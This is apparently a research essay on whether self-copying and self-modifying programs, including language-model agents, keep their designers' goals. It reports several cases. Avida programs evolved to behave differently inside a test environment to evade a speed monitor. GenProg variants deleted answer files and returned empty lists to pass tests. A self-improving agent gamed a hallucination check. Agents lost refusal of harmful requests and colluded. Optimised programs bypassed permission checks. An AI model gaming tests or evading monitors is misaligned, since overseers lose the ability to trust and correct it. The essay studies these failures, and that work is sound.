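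The argument applies only after the escape, so it can't show that designers must lose control in the first place. It also holds only if the useful function brings in no copies of its own. An escaped program that repairs other people's computers might spread because strangers choose to keep it, and doing the repairs would then produce at least as many copies as skipping them. If someone wrote a computer worm only to infect as many machines as possible, the variants that spread fastest would also serve him best.

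## What has evolved in digital experiments, with and without a task set by the designer?

In a computer experiment, researchers can set the selection criterion, save every program that ever existed and count its descendants. In some experiments programs only copy themselves, while in others a program makes extra copies if it performs a task the researchers chose.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to create evolving organisms inside a computer, not just simulate them. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the result, Tierra, a program that imitates a simple computer with room for 60,000 instructions.

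Each run starts with a single 80-instruction program called the ancestor. It finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then becomes a separate program, and both begin copying again. In *The Tierran Ancestor*, Ray says he originally wrote this program to debug the simulator and gave it no function beyond copying itself.

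The programs compete for memory and processor time. Tierra gives each of them a turn on the processor, and when memory is about 80 per cent full it starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deletes those that make many errors sooner. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differ from their parents.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one of them to a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with one short pattern and its own end with another, and the mutation turned the first pattern into the second. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying code. Its offspring couldn't reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra can run their neighbours' code, though they can't overwrite it, so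 the offspring used the copying code of any complete program nearby.

This doesn't directly harm the host, but the parasite competes with it for memory and reproduces faster because it is shorter. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying code within reach and die out, and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

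More elaborate relationships followed, including hyperparasitism. A hyperparasite looks like an ordinary host, but when a parasite runs its copying code, that code keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite uses its share of processor time to copy the hyperparasite.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
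|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Runs a neighbour's copying code, even the resistant host's |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself and also takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when it has a similar neighbour |
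| Cheat | 27 | Sits between two social programs and takes control as it passes from one to the other |

Ray designed none of these. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

Small programs did well partly because Ray gave every program an equal turn on the processor, so short ones finished copying themselves sooner. Making turns proportional to length removed this advantage. In those runs, programs stayed close to 80 instructions for a long time and then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. When Ray gave long programs more than a proportional share, one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions. So even without a task, the direction of evolution depended on a setting the designer controlled.

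Evolution didn't always benefit the programs either. In two runs, they grew much longer while the rate of copying errors per instruction stayed the same. Eventually hardly any program produced a working copy of itself, and both populations died out.

Tierra is good evidence that programs can evolve to spread by exploiting one another without anyone intending it. But it doesn't show them working against Ray's interests, because he was hoping for variety, and the parasites provided it and helped preserve it. When he put hosts of 20 different lengths together, only the eight shortest kinds remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite.

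If Ray had given the ancestor a function that was useful to him but didn't help it make copies of itself, the function would probably have been lost, like the warning in the photograph program. If all programs got equal turns, shorter mutants without the function would have spread. If turns were proportional to length, mutations would have ruined the function more slowly.

### Copying without an ancestor

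Ray had to write his first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether one could arise without a programmer. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, so most possible bytes did nothing.

In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it, and splits it back into two programs. A program can alter any byte in the joined string, including its own, so both halves may change. The computer doesn't score, delete or reward any program.

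At first the programs mostly scrambled one another, but in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this by compressing the contents of memory, because a memory full of near-identical programs compresses far better than random bytes. Self-copiers took over about as often when the computer made no random mutations, so the changes that programs made to one another were enough to produce them.

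Whether self-copiers arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, probably too long to arise by chance. When they inserted one among the random programs, its copies often took over quickly.

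Two of the same researchers later corrected the 2024 paper's claim that self-copiers arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds a self-copier as soon as it appears, before it has taken over. With interacting programs, the computer tested about 5 million programs on average before it found one. With purely random strings, it tested about 29 million, but only about 450,000 when half the bytes in those strings were instructions.

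A self-copier can spread only if it can write over other programs. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build up new strings by copying pieces of one another, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

These experiments show that copying can begin by accident, which makes the first step of a runaway process seem less remarkable. Once a self-copier appeared, its spread still depended on permissions that the researchers had granted. Neither experiment can show designers losing anything, because the programs had no purpose at the start.

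### Rewarding a task

Avida resembles Tierra, but its programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how complex abilities evolve. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs. Each program had 50 instructions, 15 needed for copying and 35 that did nothing. A new copy replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size and programs that copied faster left more descendants.

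The researchers rewarded programs for performing nine logic operations on one or two strings of 32 ones and zeros. The simplest doubled a program's speed. The hardest, called EQU ("equals"), made a program run 32 times faster. To earn this reward, a program had to output a 1 wherever two strings matched and a 0 wherever they differed, with all 32 digits correct. Repeating an operation earned no further reward.

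When the researchers rewarded all nine operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, even though those populations produced more distinct programs. Random changes almost never produce such a complicated ability all at once, and without rewards for the simpler operations, selection didn't preserve the parts from which EQU could be built. No particular part was essential, though. The researchers ran another 360 populations without the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, and 124 still evolved EQU.

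So designers can't get whatever they want just by rewarding it, but once EQU had evolved, the reward could preserve it. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and losing any one of the 35 would have destroyed the ability. Copying errors must have broken it repeatedly. EQU still lasted until the end of the experiment, more than 11,000 generations later at the ancestor's copying speed, because programs that lost it ran far more slowly and left fewer descendants.

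In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it would have reduced fitness if the researchers hadn't rewarded EQU, usually because the mutation broke a simpler operation. But Avida gave programs that performed EQU extra processor time, so they left more copies.

This is a serious problem for the claim that self-copying programs must escape their designers' goals whatever the designers do. The programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for thousands of generations, and no person chose among them, yet they kept doing what the researchers rewarded. They wouldn't count as tremes under Blackmore's 2024 definition, because people set the reward, but they show that algorithmic selection can serve designers who control which behaviours lead to more copying. The goal Lenski and colleagues set was also unusually easy to check. All 32 digits had to be right, so a program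 had little chance of earning the reward without doing the task.

### Meeting the test and missing the purpose

Most goals are harder to write down. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. Many of the programs did well on a test without doing what the researchers wanted.

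In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of legs. They gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

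The same thing happens with more practical software. GenProg, a genetic algorithm that repairs faulty programs, scores each version of a program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used it on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

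In other experiments, GenProg scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were obviously still broken. One of them had deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare and gave full marks to that program and all the others.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often evolution goes wrong. But they say the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers intend to select and what they select. With GenProg, people closed the loopholes by changing the tests or banning certain behaviour, and eventually got working repairs.

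Corrections don't always solve the problem. Some physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. After they corrected their model, evolution found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

### Two kinds of failure

A product *exploits a measure* when it scores well without doing what the measure was meant to reward. It *spreads at its designers' expense* when variants that serve the designers less well leave more copies, which is a negative covariance in the Price equation. These two failures can occur separately, so an exploited measure does not by itself show that products evolve against their designers, although people often treat it as evidence that they do.

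The sorting program shows both. The original sometimes sorted correctly, while the version that returned an empty list never did, yet that version had more offspring. The deleted files show only an exploited measure. Every program received full marks, so selection favored neither useful programs nor useless ones. Sims's falling creatures also exploited a measure, but Lehman and colleagues don't say that any good walkers lost out to them. Falling over may have been easier to evolve than walking.

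A product can also spread against its designers' interests without exploiting any measure. The photograph program without the warning spread because it was shorter and travelled faster, and no test was involved.

The clearest real case in the collection of programs spreading against their designer's interests comes from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. Programs that performed rewarded tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster, which obscured the effect he was studying. He therefore tried to stop copying speeds from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

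Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

He changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as the main population. This helped, but speeds still rose, because programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and those that passed could then copy themselves faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

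Both failures occurred in this case too. The programs passed a test without having the property it was meant to check, and the variants that spread were the ones Ofria wanted to eliminate. No one programmed them to deceive him, and they didn't need to understand the test. Any mutation that made a fast program look slow in the test environment would have spread.

But Ofria's goal made the conflict unavoidable, because he was trying to prevent faster copying in a population where selection favours it. A designer who wants good directions from a navigation program isn't in that position. Ofria also succeeded on his third attempt. His first test had measured the programs somewhere other than where they copied themselves, and they had evolved in ways that exploited the difference between the two places.

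### Programs that rewrite themselves

In the older experiments, variation came from random errors, most of which did nothing useful. Language models can now propose changes to a program deliberately. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

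It starts with one coding agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own performance and proposes a new feature.
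3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The researchers chose both tests, SWE-bench (real faults in Python software) and Polyglot (problems in several programming languages). After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had acquired better editing tools and had started trying several solutions and picking the best. The language model never changed, so only the code around it evolved.

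The archive keeps weaker agents as well as strong ones, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell twice along the way. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the results were worse. Similarly, in Avida, Lenski and colleagues found that one program that evolved EQU depended on a mutation that had more than halved its parent's fitness.

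To find out whether the agents had improved or had just adapted to the test, the researchers tried each one on the other set of problems. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, a much smaller gain over the original's 20 per cent. Both results suggest that selection favoured agents that were better at programming in general, as the researchers wanted.

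In a side experiment on reducing hallucination, where a model makes things up, one of the system's agents reportedly gamed the check instead of solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the mismatch worse. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced.

Exploiting a check doesn't mean the agents were spreading at their designers' expense. They could rewrite their own code, but the researchers had fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Those rules make the system less likely to pick a parent that already has several offspring, which works against the kind of runaway copying seen in Tierra.

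Later systems have changed parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes, scores an agent by how well its descendants do on the tests, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent offspring. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but lets agents rewrite the procedure they use to produce new agents, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several fields beyond programming. This gives the agents more influence over variation. Influence over selection would be a much bigger step, because an agent that could change which variants the system keeps could leave descendants without being good at programming. Whether such loops are approaching feral evolution, in which no one sets the selection criterion, is disputed.

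### What closed worlds leave out

In all these experiments the researchers could pause the program, inspect every descendant, change a rule and start again. Sims could change his definition of walking without upsetting customers, and Ofria could look for the flaw in his test without a competitor getting ahead. Their success in correcting mistakes is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would notice a similar problem in a product with millions of users, or be willing to fix it.

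The closed worlds also make designers look weaker than they would be in realistic conditions. Tierra had no users who could reject a program. Nobody outside the experiment wanted a copy of a Tierran parasite, and nobody lost anything when it spread. Commercial software usually has to be useful to someone before anyone installs it, so its users can reject a variant that has stopped working.

Even the Avida result has this limitation. EQU survived because the researchers controlled the supply of processor time and the programs couldn't get any elsewhere. If the programs could have got it without doing logic, those that lost EQU might have spread. The experiment shows that a designer's goal can survive thousands of generations of competition under this kind of control, but not that designers can always keep such control.

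Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He also doubted that such programs would evolve much, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops it from working, and he had designed Tierra's language to tolerate random changes better. The fragility of ordinary code provides less protection when a language model writes the changes. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were written in ordinary Python, and they still produced working descendants.

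## Can language models evolve, and what do their descendants keep?

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but never changed the model itself. In Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the model itself reproduces. The paper is a single-author manuscript submitted to the journal *Artificial Life*, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, wrote the starting programs and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked the results.

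The simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights, which an agent with access to its own files can do. The copy is exact, so Hintze concludes that such a model replicates but can't evolve. This is true of the descendants of a single file. If two different models copied themselves exactly, the one that copied faster could still crowd out the other, as in the photograph example, but evolution would then stop because no new variants could arise.

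To get copying with errors, he used a more roundabout process. A separate program, which he calls the box, runs it in four steps:

1. The box prompts a model with the words "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a text called its genome.
2. The box runs the genome as a computer program, which builds a new, untrained network.
3. The same program trains the network to reproduce the genome.
4. The box prompts the new network, which writes out its own version of the genome, and the cycle begins again.

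A language model picks each character at random, weighted by the probabilities it has learned, so a network that has memorised the genome badly makes more mistakes, and these mistakes are the mutations. The box applies the same rules to every model and never edits a genome. It also stops models from accessing one another's files, so they can't reproduce by copying their parent's weights.

The models are tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, because the computer has to train each one from scratch. Hintze followed the first one for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and the rest were dead ends, because almost any change to the code broke it. He then added comments to the genome; the computer copies these but doesn't run them. In one mutant, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited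 the mistake.

Someone still has to write the first genome. Hintze gave nine leading commercial models a description of the box, and five wrote genomes that worked. None of the small models he ran on his own computers did.

### Rewarding copies and rewarding speed

To test whether selection could improve a model's copying, Hintze started with a deliberately bad copier. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome contained 48 lines that set the size of the network and how it trained, so a mutation could adjust these settings without breaking the program.

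He gave each of 100 models a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. Training used part of the budget, and each offspring used one trillion of what remained. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. A model could therefore leave more descendants either by training with fewer operations or by producing fewer broken copies.

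After 16 generations, average copy fidelity had risen to 92 per cent. The population nearly died out early on, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce in the first three generations after the ancestor's. Two mutations explain most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. The first made the network wider, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

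This is evolution by natural selection in a population of language models, although the models were small and only one run was reported. Nobody scored the models on a task, but Hintze chose the resource budget and the amount needed to produce an offspring. These choices determined how much of an advantage accurate copying gave compared with training that used few resources.

An earlier run shows how much the rule for choosing parents matters. The box chose parents in proportion to how little compute they had used in training. By generation 17, a mutation had destroyed one model's settings, so it barely trained its network. The box picked that model in 99 of the 100 parent draws. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The mutant had exploited the selection measure, but it had not evolved for its own benefit, because it left no grandchildren.

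### A story, a hundred facts and a game

Hintze next gave the models content unrelated to copying. Following a whole population for hundreds of generations would have taken too much computation, so he followed single lines of descent. At each step, one model's offspring competed and the best became the next parent, even if it was worse than its own parent.

The first lineage carried an abridged short story, Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*. The contest rewarded copying accurately with few resources, and the story did not affect success. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and some of its words, shrinking from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Meanwhile, the models reduced the resources used per copy more than 20,000-fold.

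Hintze describes the changes to the story as drift, which is probably right for the misspellings. But a shorter genome also takes fewer resources to copy, so selection may have favoured the deletions. In the Price equation, the deletions would then give a negative covariance between content and copying, while the misspellings are only copying errors.

The second lineage carried 100 facts written as questions and answers. The ancestor answered every question correctly, but accuracy again did not count in the contest. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated, mostly in the question. One became a question about what "Sporo" people played at Wimbledon. The model still answered 84 questions correctly, so the knowledge decayed gradually.

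In the third lineage, the contest rewarded only a model's score in a simple computer game, as long as the model could still produce at least one working offspring. The genome included a table of 64 letters that controlled the game's player, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The ancestor handled 47.5 per cent of the blocks correctly. No player without a memory can do better than 77.5 per cent, because it can't tell the two sizes apart at a single glance. At step 107, after about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, the player handled every block correctly.

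Hintze had helped this lineage considerably by including a device in its genome that randomly varied about one in sixteen letters of the table during training, while the network memorised the rest accurately. He expects the lineage would have improved much more slowly without this device.

Meanwhile, parts of the copying machinery decayed. A mutation at step 2 roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy in two of every three models. At step 97, another mutation damaged the device that varied the table, so the device could no longer write three of its twelve letters. Copying still remained fairly accurate. On average, 16 of a model's 20 offspring matched it outside the table.

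These results are mixed. The models lost the story and the facts, just as the photograph program lost its warning, because the loss didn't leave them with fewer descendants. But in the game lineage, the models kept and improved their ability to do the designer's task while their copying machinery deteriorated. Selection removed damage to that machinery only when it left a model with no working offspring. So if a designer controls the selection criterion, a self-copying product can get better at its job even as it gets worse at copying itself.

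It is hard to say how fast this happens in other systems, because Hintze reports only one lineage for each kind of content, and a single lineage is especially vulnerable to chance. In a large population, models without the damage could have replaced the damaged ones. He also set the criterion in all three cases, so we can't tell from these lineages which criterion would prevail if nobody set one.

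### Lineages that stop mutating

A model can avoid training its offspring by handing down its weights. Hintze tried this with models that wrote a short program to copy their own weights and change a few at random. The weights are the genome here, since a mistake in the program can spoil one offspring but only changes to the weights pass to later generations.

The models played the same game as before. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. None came close to perfect play. Average accuracy rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. About 70 per cent of each model's text was copying code, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the model's ability to reproduce.

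Twelve other populations at this rate stopped mutating. In all twelve, nearly every working model had gained the same two characters in the instruction that changed the weights. These characters turned the rest of the instruction into a comment, so the computer ignored it and copied the weights exactly. The models with this change spread because none of their offspring had harmful mutations. When Hintze tried to prevent this by barring exact copies from reproducing, all 80 populations in the new experiment died out.

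Selection tends to lower mutation rates in living things too, since most mutations that have an effect are harmful, but no organism can copy itself perfectly. Because software can, selection may eventually stop it from evolving. This isn't necessarily good for designers, since a lineage that stops evolving keeps whatever traits it has at the time, which in these populations meant mediocre play. Designers could also deliberately have their goals copied exactly, before anything has gone wrong.

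### Teaching a successor

A genome of a few thousand characters can't contain everything a useful language model has learned. For a test with a real model, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights but is small by current standards. Its makers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

He first trained the model to write out a genome. The model then generated a large body of text, and a new network, starting from random weights, learned to predict each next token as its parent would. At regular intervals, the new network also trained on the genome itself.

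After about 2 billion tokens, it could copy the genome well but had acquired much less of its parent's knowledge:

| Test | Parent | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Success rate on easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |
| Success rate on medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Success rate on hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

On seven standard tests, the offspring's lead over random guessing was about a third of its parent's. But when it wrote out 16 genomes, 13 worked, and 11 of those were exact. The genome presumably survived much better than the knowledge because the training included separate drills on it. Such a process could pass on a product's ability to copy itself while losing most of what made it useful, but only if someone sets up the training that way.

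Making this one offspring took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a high-end graphics card. Hintze estimates that training 100 better offspring on 10 billion tokens each would take a single card about four and a half years, and concludes that evolving a population of good copies this way is infeasible for now. He measured only the first generation in detail. One grandchild, trained on much less text, had no working offspring.

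In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation learned from text that the previous one had written. After twelve generations, about four in five of the rarer words had disappeared. A calculation based on drift alone predicted the losses to within 3 percentage points, so the words could disappear without selection against them.

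Designers can prevent such losses without selecting for anything. When Le took 30 per cent of each generation's training text directly from the book, about three quarters of the rarer words remained after twelve generations. When each generation also trained on all the earlier text, all the rarer words survived. Unselected content decayed in Hintze's lineages partly because nobody restored it.

A trait can also last surprisingly long without help. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion weights to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. They had it write lists of numbers, kept only the digits and punctuation, and used these to train a fresh copy of the model as it was before the owl training. They repeated this for ten generations. The first generation named owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers and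 the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the original model never did so in 300 answers.

When the researchers removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. So designers can't assume that an unwanted trait will fade, or that it is gone because the model no longer shows it.

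This result may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three lineages for starting models that had written plenty of usable numbers. The preference died out in another lineage whose starting model had written few. Every generation also began from the same original model, which may have made the trait easier to pass on.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Agents can also change without descendants, by recording what earned them rewards and consulting that record before they act. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gradually weakens behaviour that developers trained into a model.

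In their first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by writing and running code or by reasoning alone. Running code was more reliable on hard problems but carried a penalty of 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for reasoning. The researchers trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use code. One version learned from pairs of good and bad responses (DPO), and the other received rewards for correct answers and for using code (GRPO). The agents then worked through up to five rounds of easy problems, with their earlier results in the prompt, before attempting one of 157 hard problems.

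| Model | Used code, no practice | Used code, five rounds | Correct, no practice | Correct, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The two trained versions began ahead of the untrained one and ended slightly behind it, the DPO version by only two questions. The decline was also uneven, as the DPO version fell to 43.3 per cent after two rounds and rose to 52.2 after three.

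The agents' weights never changed, and no agent made copies of itself, so this is learning and not natural selection, even though Han and colleagues call it self-evolution. As with the decay of the 100 facts, the trained habit no longer helped. Here it was even a disadvantage, because using code on an easy problem lost half a point. The agents responded sensibly to the problems they had practised on, and the habit failed when the problems changed.

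In the second experiment, behaviour spread by imitation. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, everyone's money grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, those who had tried to collude lost 20 per cent. When success needed four agents, training against collusion lowered its opening rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO, but the rate climbed over the next two rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When success needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged the others, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

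"Collusion" may be too strong a word, since in the example prompt it means paying into a shared fund that benefits everyone. The experiment still shows that success or failure in the first round can determine whether trained behaviour lasts.

Training held up better in a third experiment, where groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Over six rounds, untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their assigned side. The DPO version rarely did, and it didn't do so more often as the rounds went on.

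Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger loss in a trait developers care about more, the refusal of harmful requests. They let a programming agent collect notes on strategies from its own work over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand, and 54.4 per cent once it could use these notes. Models that changed their own weights by training on tasks they had generated also became less safe in every case the researchers tested. The practice rewarded completing tasks but not refusing. Refusal may have faded for lack of reward, or the reward for completing tasks may have actively weakened it. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

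The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says it is still an open question whether safeguards survive when a system changes itself many times. The best evidence that they can survive a shorter series of changes comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models repeatedly edited small programs to make them more efficient. The programs had to check that a user had permission before acting. One common edit made a program reuse an earlier permission and check again only if the user's own record had changed.

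After eight rounds of edits, the researchers changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without altering that record. Programs that relied on the shortcut now acted without permission. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing such a program because it had scored high under the old rules, even though each of those runs had already produced a correct alternative. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and continued the search with the updated scores, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed. Three of these programs still acted without permission in separate tests that the system had never used for selection.

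## What do mathematical models say about when designers' goals persist?

A theorem is a better test of a claim about what must happen than an experiment, because it covers every population that meets its assumptions and not just the ones someone ran. In April 2026, Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, published theorems about AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. The human designers in this model control the selection criterion but not which new variants appear.

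### A tree of designs

In 1930 Ronald Fisher showed that, without mutation, average fitness never falls from one generation to the next, and it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half the programs in a population leave two copies and half leave four, average fitness is 3 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises to 3.33 in the next generation.

Fisher's result doesn't carry over to self-designing AI systems, because a successor may have little in common with the system that designed it. Harris therefore places all possible programs on a tree that starts from one original and only branches forwards. A copy of an old program counts as a new point on the tree. The population then follows this equation:

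**y(t) = (QF)^t y(0)**

- y(t) lists the abundance of every program after t generations, and y(0) is the starting population.
- F contains each program's fitness, which here means the computing resources that people give to its descendants.
- Q contains the probability that each program will propose each possible successor.

Multiplying by F and then by Q gives the next generation, and the exponent t repeats this t times. Suppose a program has an abundance of 1 and a fitness of 3, and proposes successor X two thirds of the time and successor Y one third of the time. The next generation then contains 2 units of X and 1 of Y. Real computing power is limited, so only the proportions matter. People set F, while Q depends on how the programs work.

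Fitness in a single generation is a poor guide to long-run success, since a program may earn plenty of computing power and then design useless successors. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent:

**g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows**

Z(s) is the total abundance of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. The exponent is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.1 eventually outnumbers it, despite its lower peak fitness.

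A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's total includes all of the descendant's offspring. Any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share, even if it does well for a while.

### When fitness rises and when usefulness follows

Fitness need not rise. If every program designs only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse than the program that designed it, people have no alternatives to select from, so fitness falls however carefully they assess the programs. Even designers who control the selection criterion depend on the programs to design successors worth selecting.

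The outlook improves if at least a fixed fraction, which Harris calls η (eta), of every program's successors are as fit as the program itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach. This guarantee is weak. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 10, the growth factor is only guaranteed to be at least 1, and average fitness can keep rising and falling for ever.

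A much stronger result holds if programs can make locked copies, which only ever produce more copies of themselves. Suppose every program has at least a fixed chance, say 1 per cent, of producing a locked copy of itself, and fitness has an upper limit. Average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, and programs with lower fitness shrink to a negligible share.

The reason is that locked copies lose nothing to bad redesigns. A locked line with a fitness of 5 multiplies by five every generation, so it eventually outnumbers every line that multiplies more slowly. When a fitter program appears, it starts a new locked line, which overtakes the old one. This happens even if 99 per cent of redesigns fail. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, much as exact copying took over in some of Hintze's populations.

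High fitness is good for designers only if it goes with usefulness. Harris allows programs with the same fitness to differ in how useful they are. If average usefulness at each level of fitness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the population's average usefulness settles at the average for the highest fitness, which may be disappointing. For example, if people give the most computing power to programs that answer confidently, and the most confident programs are right 60 per cent of the time, the population's accuracy settles at 60 per cent, even if more hesitant programs are right more often.

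The guarantee fails if a rare program can do unlimited harm. Suppose any program with zero fitness causes a catastrophe. Such programs become increasingly rare, but failed redesigns can keep producing a few, and if the harm has no limit, even a tiny share can outweigh all the good the others do.

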